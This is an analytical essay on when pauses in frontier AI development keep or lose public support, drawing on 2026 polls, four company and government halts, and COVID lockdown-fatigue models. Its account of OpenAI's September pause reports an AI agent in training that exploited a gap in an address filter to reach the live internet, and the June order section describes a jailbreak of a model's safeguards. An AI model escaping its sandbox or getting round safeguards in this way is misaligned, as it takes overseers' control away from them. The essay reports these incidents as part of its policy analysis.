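The danger is also likely to be greater at the time of a second AI pause than at the first. AI models keep getting more capable, so a pause in 2028 would respond to more powerful systems than a pause in 2026, though safety research may have advanced as well. In the pandemic, the danger rose and then fell. England's second wave killed more people than its first, and vaccines then made each infection much less dangerous. People tolerated more restrictions when the danger was high, so later AI pauses should have more support, provided that people can see the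 danger.

But a later pause would also cost businesses and investors more, because by 2028 businesses will probably rely on AI for more of their work and investors will have spent more on it. It is hard to predict whether fear or dependence will grow faster. A rise in support from one pause to the next would also be hard to interpret, because people might have become used to pausing or might be more frightened.

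### Whose patience could run out first

The public would barely notice most training pauses, so the people most likely to end one early are those who fund AI, build it, pay for it or want it for national defence.

Investors have bet on rapid growth. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, shortly before it filed for a stock market listing (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A pause of a few weeks would hardly affect that bet, but a two-year pause would undermine the reason many of them invested. Once a company's shares trade publicly, investors who lose patience can sell the same day, and executives will see the price fall.

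Staff at AI companies may lose patience with a refusal to pause rather than with a pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a staff meeting in September 2026 at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies. By then, employees had resigned and former researchers had issued widely shared warnings. A company that depends on scarce researchers may therefore risk more by refusing to pause than by pausing, at least for a short time.

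Paying users notice quickly when a model disappears or gets worse, but a training pause need not affect them. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan that September because heavy demand for its Astra model was straining its computers. Training uses similar computers, so a training pause might even free some for customers.

National security officials want to use powerful models and keep adversaries from using them. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company wouldn't let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A few months later, the government forced two Anthropic models offline because it feared that hostile users could bypass their safeguards. A Commerce Department spokesman quoted by Fortune (2026) said the talks that followed aimed to protect security and keep America the world leader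 in AI. These officials may quickly tire of a pause that delays their own access to the next model, even if they readily support one that keeps a model from foreigners.

### What Americans told pollsters

The poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast came from the AP-NORC Center, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It asked about the pace of AI development in the United States, which another 27% thought was about right and 8% thought was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

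The pace was too fast for 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. COVID-19 restrictions in the United States also began with majority support in both parties, so early agreement may not last. Adults under 30 were more concerned than those over 60, although Labow lists earlier AP-NORC research that found young adults led in adopting AI. So it isn't clear that the heaviest users, who might lose most from a pause, would oppose one.

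People seem less worried than officials about helping rivals. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten people thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But most people also rated economic growth as highly important, and about half gave promoting innovation the same rating.

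The CBS News poll of 18 September found support for slowing AI but not for stopping it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also optimistic about the scientific advances AI could bring, so they had something to lose from a long pause.

Americans held similar views three years earlier. In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that wants stricter regulation, found that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. The pollsters asked different questions, so the difference between 72% and 64% isn't evidence that support has fallen. But the two results suggest that the wish for slower AI is more than a brief reaction to the incidents of 2026.

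### Support before anyone has paid for it

During those three years, however, people could tell pollsters that AI was developing too fast without having to give up a product, a pension gain or an expected treatment. A better test of tolerance would be to ask people whether they support a particular pause, given what they would lose by it, and to ask them again after they had lived with it for some months.

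Support for Stockholm's congestion charge fell as the trial approached and rose once people were paying it. Support during a real AI pause could likewise be lower or higher than the 64% in the AP-NORC poll.

People may also want something a training pause can't give them. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the poll, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. A pause in training more capable models wouldn't stop employers from replacing workers with existing ones. If people supported a pause to save their jobs and then lost them anyway, they might well conclude it had failed, even if it had given researchers time to prevent a disaster.

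People also have little confidence in the politicians who would have to order a pause. When AP-NORC asked which party people trusted more on AI, 23% said the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. In the pandemic, by contrast, trust in government rose during the first lockdowns, so it had further to fall.

### Four halts in less than six months

Governments and companies halted some AI work four times between June and November 2026. These halts tell us more about the people who ordered them than about the public, because only the first took anything away from ordinary users:

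| When | Who ordered it | What stopped | How long | Who lost most directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | US Commerce Department | All use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 for some users of Mythos 5 | Customers and Anthropic |
| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | OpenAI |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |
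| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic and its shareholders |

### The government's order in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. Three days later, it received an order barring foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company turned both models off for everyone.

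According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter didn't explain the danger in any detail. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass ("jailbreak") Fable's safeguards. It had examined the technique and thought the flaws it exposed were only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could find too. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* traces the order to researchers at Amazon who had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack.

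On 26 June the government let a limited group use Mythos 5 again. Bove puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Ordinary customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with new safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. Within days, users complained that Fable 5 also refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding work than before. They were objecting to the new restrictions as well as to the model's earlier absence. These complaints can't show how many of Fable's users were unhappy.

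The halt made further intervention easier. Anthropic promised to give officials its frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Before OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July, it had to let the government preview them. Officials and companies now had a procedure for reviewing models before release, as the habit picture predicts, though the government may have wanted one even without the halt.

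The US government issued the order under its power over exports, which covers foreigners' access to technology. That power probably would not allow officials to stop an American company from training a model for American use. The speed of the order therefore may not show that the government could quickly arrange a domestic pause, as some of Katja Grace's readers thought it did.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. A rule that strict would be hard to use often. The lack of explanation also affects public tolerance, since people complained to Australia's COVID-19 inquiry that governments rarely published the advice behind their decisions.

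### OpenAI paused twice

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules. Forlini reports that these rules had already committed OpenAI to pausing at that level.

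The company used the two weeks to strengthen the closed environments in which it trains models and to monitor more of their activity. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of the cost is ongoing, because the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Outside experts estimated that the computing needed to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million, but the full cost is unknown.

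Customers lost very little. Product work continued during the pause, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman acknowledged that the greater focus on safety would have a downside but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. He treated a pause as a way to earn public trust, whereas people who want to save pauses for later fear that an early pause will use up that trust.

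The next incident came on 20 September. An AI agent was practising searches on a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to have access to the live internet. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in the filter that decides which addresses a computer can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to halt all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and retested the system. It resumed on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

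OpenAI's August and September pauses are the closest thing AI has to a first and second lockdown. They were only about a month apart, yet the second covered more of the company's work. If the August pause had used up much of OpenAI's willingness to stop, we would expect it to have tried a narrower pause in September. The result fits the idea that pausing becomes a habit, or that willingness to pause recovers quickly. But the second incident undermined an assumption behind OpenAI's safety argument, so the company had a strong reason to pause regardless of what it had done in August.

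OpenAI also made it easier to pause again. Under the monitoring system it introduced in August, staff who receive an urgent alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it.

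It is less clear whether OpenAI became more willing to stop alone. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to the AI-assisted summary, OpenAI also said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI has also promised to promote international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. This could mean that pausing alone had become harder to justify inside the company. But in August its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for tools to coordinate pacing between companies and countries, so the preference for acting together wasn't new.

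### Anthropic's delay had no incident behind it

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model mainly to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the delay was a precaution and that the company would extend it if necessary. Dario Amodei considered the six-week delay a substantial sacrifice because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

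The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, so it is an early test of investors' patience. Their reaction in the first days is limited evidence, because they might easily accept a six-week delay but object to a second, or they might decide that a company that avoids accidents is a safer investment. A change in the share price would also be hard to attribute to the delay alone, because Amodei proposed new legislation in the same essay.

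Anthropic said at the start that its delay might get longer, so it avoided the mistake that made some Italians less willing to isolate when their lockdown lasted longer than they had expected. But unlike OpenAI, it had no incident to cite, so its delay is more likely to look needless afterwards.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, repeated sacrifices have not used up the company's willingness to make more. That is encouraging, but it is the company's own account, and Anthropic was doing well enough to absorb the losses. A developer short of money might not be able to pause at all.

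AP-NORC conducted its poll during OpenAI's September pause, and CBS News published its poll between OpenAI's two pauses. Neither poll can measure how the pauses affected public support, because their questions differed and many respondents may not have known about any pause.

### Who should set the pace?

Companies that decide to slow down may be accused of acting in their own interest. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers argued that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

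Competition law exists partly to stop rival companies from agreeing to hold back better products, so companies that pause together to keep their relative positions risk a lawsuit. A company that pauses alone faces little legal risk but loses ground to its competitors. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, whereas Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. A pause required by law would avoid both problems, since companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal.

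The case is weak evidence of how most paying users feel, because a few people can bring a lawsuit, perhaps in the hope of compensation. These subscribers were also objecting to the prospect of slower progress rather than the loss of a service. But the case shows that a pause agreed between companies could meet organised opposition before it begins.

Some people who want AI companies restrained also object to letting those companies set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions come first, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also thinks that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they hindered it.

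Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, as regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company have no such backing. Karpf argues that if they earned a fifth as much as the staff beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's funders paid them equally well, he argues, they would have a stake in its success. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

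Amodei partly answers this objection in his November essay, because he now wants a law to require evaluators, outside testing and limits on the pace of AI. But his company would still have helped to design the rules that governed it. Karpf would prefer regulators to set the rules, and thinks the Federal Trade Commission could already do more to hold companies liable for harm their products cause.

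This disagreement affects how long people would tolerate a pause, since the Stockholm vote and the Cummings affair both suggest that people care whether a restriction is fair. They might not care much who ordered a six-week delay that they never noticed. But if they saw the early pauses as a way for leading companies to protect themselves, politicians would find it harder to win support for a compulsory pause with real downsides.

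## Under what conditions does an early pause cost support, and when does it build it?

Researchers who modelled COVID-19 lockdowns had to decide how fast people tire of restrictions and how fast they recover. Their models express the stock, muscle and habit pictures in numbers, which makes it easier to see what each would mean for an early pause, though they can't forecast the politics of AI.

### Lockdown models with and without fatigue

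Caulkins, Grass and colleagues (2020), in *How long should the COVID-19 lockdown continue?*, looked for the best dates to start and end a single lockdown in the year before a vaccine arrived, weighing deaths against lost economic output. Their model left out fatigue but assumed that people stay somewhat more careful after a lockdown than they were before it, and that a longer lockdown makes them more careful afterward.

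At a certain value placed on preventing a death, two very different lockdowns could be exactly equally good. One began on day 53, lasted 43 days, lost about 9% of the year's output and cut the harm from deaths by about a quarter. The other ran from day 4 to day 290, lost nearly half of the output and prevented 86% of the harm. A government that put a slightly higher value on preventing a death should choose the long lockdown, and one that put a very low value on it should have no lockdown.

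Leaving fatigue out of a model can lead to advice that few governments could follow. Caulkins, Grass and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Optimal Lockdown Strategies*, updated the model for a more contagious variant and an 18-month wait for a vaccine. In the updated model, a country that had locked down promptly did best by staying locked down until about day 500.

In between, Caulkins, Grass and colleagues (2021), in *The optimal lockdown intensity for COVID-19*, built a model with fatigue. It also let the government lock down more than once and vary how strict it was. Fatigue changes according to this equation:

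dz/dt = κ₁(1 − γ) − κ₂z

Here z is the public's fatigue, and dz/dt is how fast it is changing. γ is the share of the normal workforce still at work, so 1 − γ is the share the lockdown has put out of work, which represents how strict the lockdown is. κ₁ is how quickly a lockdown tires people, and the researchers set it at 0.15. κ₂ is how quickly people recover, and they set it at 0.2, so roughly a fifth of the existing fatigue fades each day.

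Suppose a lockdown puts 40% of workers out of work. Fatigue rises by 0.06 a day at first, but as it builds up, more of it fades each day. It levels off at 0.3, when as much fades each day as the lockdown adds. If a lockdown stopped all work permanently, fatigue would level off at 0.75, its highest possible value.

Fatigue weakens a lockdown because tired people take fewer precautions. At maximum fatigue, a lockdown loses 45% of its effect on the spread of the virus. In the example, fatigue is at 40% of its maximum, so the lockdown loses 18% of its effect. It cuts transmission to about 48% of the normal rate, compared with 36% without fatigue.

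The best policy again depended on the value of preventing a death, measured in years of GDP per person. Below about 14 years, no lockdown was best. Between 14 and 44 years, one short, early lockdown was best. Between 44 and 49, two lockdowns were best, one early and one shortly before the vaccine arrived. Above 49, one long lockdown was best. Published estimates of this value range from about 10 to 150 years, so a reasonable government could have chosen any of these policies.

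Without fatigue, one long lockdown became the best policy at about 33 years, rather than 49 with fatigue, and two lockdowns were best only if the virus was more contagious. Fatigue therefore made long lockdowns less attractive and created a narrow range in which it was better to take a break and lock down again.

In the plan with two lockdowns, the second starts before infections have risen again. Caulkins and colleagues warn that people might be highly critical of a new round of hardship "seemingly without cause". Their equation leaves out that reaction, because fatigue in it depends only on how strict and how long the lockdowns are, not on whether they look necessary.

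The strength of the fatigue effect is also close to a guess. In a 2020 working paper, Caulkins and colleagues set the maximum loss at 5%, not 45%. In the published paper, they justify including fatigue by their "sense" that public tolerance wanes in many places.

### How fast patience comes back

At the recovery rate Caulkins and colleagues assumed, half of people's fatigue disappears within three and a half days of a lockdown ending, and less than 1% is left after a month. One lockdown can weaken the next only if there is almost no gap between them, so the model gives no reason to save people's tolerance for a later lockdown.

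Carnehl, Fukuda and Kos (2022), in *Time-varying Cost of Distancing*, assumed a much slower recovery, with fatigue fading by about 1% a day. At that rate, about 70% of the fatigue remains after five weeks, which was roughly the gap between England's second and third lockdowns. Half remains after 69 days, and about 3% after a year.

An early lockdown can lead to a higher peak of infections if people recover slowly from the fatigue it causes. Carnehl and colleagues simulated a China-style lockdown that began on day 10, lasted a year and cut social activity by 75%. When it ended, people were so tired of distancing that, at the peak, 27% of the population was infected at the same time. Without a lockdown, people still grew tired of the distancing they did voluntarily, but the peak was only 15%.

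This is the best support any of these models gives for saving patience, but it probably exaggerates the effect of fatigue. Carnehl and colleagues chose the fatigue values that made the simulated peak match China's real one. They kept the virus as contagious as it was in early 2020, although the wave after China's reopening was Omicron, which spread much more easily. The fatigue values therefore had to account for infections caused by the new variant.

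The model also leaves out deaths and vaccines, so it doesn't count the benefit of delaying infections until people can be protected. A pause in AI training would look as bad as a lockdown does in this model if nobody used the pause to make AI safer, because it would tire people and leave them facing the same danger afterwards.

The models differ mainly in their recovery rate, which is how fast fatigue fades. If the rate is zero, fatigue never fades, and tolerance is a stock that restrictions use up. If it is above zero, tolerance recovers with rest, like a muscle, and the rate determines how long that takes. Treating tolerance as a habit requires a separate term for what people gain from a restriction, such as the lasting caution in the 2020 lockdown model. Caulkins and colleagues dropped that term when they added fatigue, so neither of their models includes both fatigue and habit.

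### An illustrative calculation for AI

A simple example with invented numbers can include both. It shows how the quantities fit together, but not how large they are.

A simple model has two chances to pause AI, one early and one late. Tolerance for a pause, T, starts at 60 out of 100, and the chance that people accept the late pause is T/100, which is initially 60%. An early pause lowers T by c = 30 points. A share r = 0.5 of those points comes back before the late pause, so the lasting loss is 15 points. The early pause also adds g points, because people have lived through a pause and officials have learned how to run one. The late pause is worth V = 10, and leaders recognise the right moment for it with probability q.

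Suppose g = 5. Tolerance when the late pause is due is then 60 − 15 + 5 = 50, so the chance of acceptance has fallen from 60% to 50%. If leaders are certain to recognise the right moment, the early pause has cost a tenth of the late pause's value, or 1.0. In general, the early pause is worth making if:

its own value > q × ((1 − r)c − g)/100 × V

If leaders have only an even chance of recognising the moment for a late pause, the threshold falls to 0.5, because saving public tolerance for that pause is worth less when it may never happen.

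Carl Shulman's argument for waiting illustrates these values. If AI research were running ten times faster by the time of the late pause, that pause would be worth 10 and the early one 1, measured by progress held back. That is exactly the threshold when q = 1 and g = 5. So even if the late pause is ten times as valuable, the early one can be worth making when it reduces the chance of the late one by only ten percentage points. But progress held back isn't the same as safety gained. If researchers in 2023 had little use for the extra time, as Dario Amodei believes, a pause then would have been worth less than 1.

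The threshold varies widely between the three pictures:

| Picture of tolerance | Share recovered (r) | Points gained (g) | Tolerance when the late pause is due | Threshold if q = 1 | Threshold if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 0 | 0 | 30 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Muscle, half rested | 0.5 | 0 | 45 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Muscle, half rested, with some learning | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Muscle, fully rested | 1 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
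| Strong habit | 0.5 | 20 | 65 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

In the last row, the early pause makes the late one more likely, so it would be worth making even if it achieved nothing else. With these values of c and r, an early pause makes a late one more likely whenever g is above 15.

The lockdown models suggest that r = 0.5 is pessimistic for pauses that are far apart. Even at the slower rate that Carnehl and colleagues used, half of the lost tolerance would return in about ten weeks. After a year, less than one of the 30 points would remain lost, and the threshold would be below 0.1 even if people had learned nothing. But those rates describe recovery from fatigue with social distancing. Distrust of a government may fade much more slowly, and a law that limits the government's powers doesn't weaken with time.

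The formula also leaves out a company's or country's lead over its rivals. Suppose one country pauses alone, its rivals catch up, and the late pause is then worth 8 instead of 10. With g = 5 and q = 1, the expected value of the late pause falls from 6 to 4. The threshold doubles from 1.0 to 2.0, and half of the new threshold comes from the lost lead rather than from public patience.

### Recognising the right moment

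Several epidemic models show how much can go wrong when a government can act only once. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (2020) considers a single 28-day intervention against a virus like COVID-19. With perfect timing, it cuts the peak from about 30% of the population infected at once to under 15%. If the intervention starts a week early, infections surge again when it ends, and starting a week late is even worse.

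In *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic* (2022), starting a 20-day lockdown too early leads to about as many total infections as starting it too late. Starting a lockdown a week earlier without changing its end date can even increase total infections, because it leaves more people to be infected in a second wave. Extending a lockdown at the end never increases the total.

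These results support the idea that a restriction can come too early, but they also show that the timing has to be precise, even for a planner who knows exactly how the virus spreads. *Modelling COVID-19 outbreaks in USA with distinct testing, lockdown speed and fatigue* includes fatigue and still finds that speed is the critical factor, with slow lockdowns leading to roughly ten times as many cases. Britain acted late in March 2020 and again that September, when it had much better data. Nobody has an equivalent of infection figures for AI, so setting q close to 1 would be optimistic.

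An early pause might increase q. To run one, a government would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, test for them and settle who can order a halt, and this work would help it recognise the next dangerous moment. Suppose q is 0.5 without an early pause and 0.6 with one, and g is 5. The late pause then has an expected value of 3 either way (0.5 × 0.6 × 10 without the early pause and 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 with it), because the better judgement makes up for the lost tolerance.

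A government could also improve its judgement without pausing, by paying for tests of AI models and requiring companies to report their results. That would raise q without using up any tolerance, and it would strengthen the case for waiting.

### What changes the numbers

The amount of tolerance a pause uses up, c, depends partly on whether people can see why it is happening and what will end it, and partly on whether it works. In *Impact of adherence and stringency on the effectiveness of lockdown measures*, a simulated government waits until infections are high and then imposes moderately strict rules that people follow poorly. Infections fall too slowly for the government to lift the rules, and as the lockdown drags on, many people lose interest in protecting their health. Similarly, if an AI pause has so many exemptions that developers never meet the conditions for ending it, it could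 use up more tolerance than a short, strict pause would.

A pause that looks unnecessary afterwards may reduce public support only slightly the first time, but more if this happens repeatedly. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones. People who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, but warnings about a hazard become less effective after many false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, modeled weather warnings with compliance falling as false alarms become more common. Forecasters can then make their warnings more useful by accounting for lost compliance when they decide how likely a storm must be to justify a warning. Governments could treat AI pauses similarly, requiring stronger evidence of danger for the fifth pause than for the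 first.

Recovery, r, depends on time and on what people are recovering from. Someone who was merely tired of a restriction may feel better within weeks of its end. Someone who lost a career because of it, or watched the people in charge ignore it, has a grievance that won't go away just because the restriction has ended. So how fair a pause is, and how the people who order it behave, may matter more for the next pause than for the current one.

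The gain, g, is the hardest to measure because researchers can usually see only the net change in support. In Stockholm, support for the congestion charge probably rose by about 9 points between the two rounds, so the gains must have exceeded any lasting loss by about that much, though the referendum also helped. If the lasting loss had been 15 points, as in the example, g would have been about 24.

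The table lists the main conditions that affect these quantities:

| Condition | What it favours | Best evidence | How strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can see the danger (c) | Support that lasts, or revives as the danger grows | Dutch support for COVID rules fell and rose with hospital admissions | Fairly strong for COVID; AI has no daily count |
| The government gives an expected end date and a test for ending the pause (c) | A smaller loss, unless the date slips unexpectedly | Italians were more likely to plan to isolate less if an extension was longer than they had expected | Moderate; people reported intentions, not behaviour |
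| The burden is fair (c and r) | A smaller loss that heals; unfairness leaves lasting resentment | Inquiries in Australia and New Zealand found that vaccine mandates damaged trust | Moderate; people with strong feelings were more likely to give evidence |
| People trust whoever makes the rule (c and r) | A smaller loss that heals | Confidence in government fell in England, but not in Scotland or Wales, after the Cummings story | Strong for trust, weak for behaviour |
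| There is time to recover (r) | A smaller loss by the next pause | Fatigue fell in Germany and Italy as governments loosened the rules | Weak on how long a gap people need |
| People see what the pause achieved (g) | More support for the next one | Australians who thought their government was handling the virus effectively trusted it more | Weak; people who trust a government may judge it more kindly |
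| Staff, rules and monitoring stay in place (g and q) | A next pause that is easier to order and enforce | The US halted funding for risky virus research in 2014 and again in 2025 | Weak; COVID-19 probably did more to cause the second halt |

There is better evidence about what makes people lose patience than about what makes them more willing to pause again, partly because lockdowns and mandates were so burdensome that researchers and inquiries had good reason to look for harm. Stockholm's congestion charge is the clearest case of a restriction that gained support, but it is weak evidence that support depends on seeing results, because belief in the charge's benefits hardly changed. People may not need proof that a pause worked if they found it easy to live with.

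Some of the conditions also conflict. A long gap between pauses gives people time to recover, but officials forget how to run a pause and developers stop expecting one. A government could reduce this conflict by keeping inspectors in data centres and rehearsing a shutdown during the gap. That would preserve much of g and put little burden on the public, though AI companies would still have to put up with the inspections.

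An expected end date can conflict with a test that developers must pass before the pause ends. If the date arrives before they pass, the government must either disappoint people who expected the pause to end then or let developers resume too soon. Publishing progress on the test during the pause would make a delay less surprising.

### When the arithmetic gives the wrong answer

The example assumes that each point of tolerance lost reduces the chance of a later pause by one percentage point. That may be roughly true when many people and institutions influence the decision, but a referendum works differently. If a pause needs more than half of the vote, it still passes when support falls from 60% to 55%, but fails when support falls to 50%. In the example, that larger fall would mean a loss of 10 instead of 1.0.

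Tolerance can also drop suddenly, as it seemed to in China in 2022. An AI pause might lose very little support in its first five months and a great deal in the sixth, for example because investors had expected it to end by then. A government that measured the loss in the first few months and assumed support would keep falling at the same rate would badly underestimate the risk of continuing.

If AI caused a serious and visible catastrophe, people might accept a pause whatever they had thought of the previous one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a catastrophe happens before the late pause is due and makes it certain that people will accept one. The tolerance that an early pause used up then matters only in the other half of cases, so the threshold falls from 1.0 to 0.5. But relying on a catastrophe to restore support would be reckless, because it might come too late for a pause to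 help.

The example also assumes that the early pause happens. If campaigners ask for one and fail, they could lose credibility, as Nick Bostrom fears, which would reduce tolerance without providing any of the early pause's value. Any familiarity the campaign creates, as Holly Elmore expects it to, would count towards g.

The biggest simplification is treating tolerance as one number, because plenty of one kind can't always make up for a shortage of another. Suppose an early pause leaves public support at 65%, but angry legislators respond by taking away the government's power to order another pause. The formula would show that the early pause had made the next one more likely, even though nobody would have the authority to start it.
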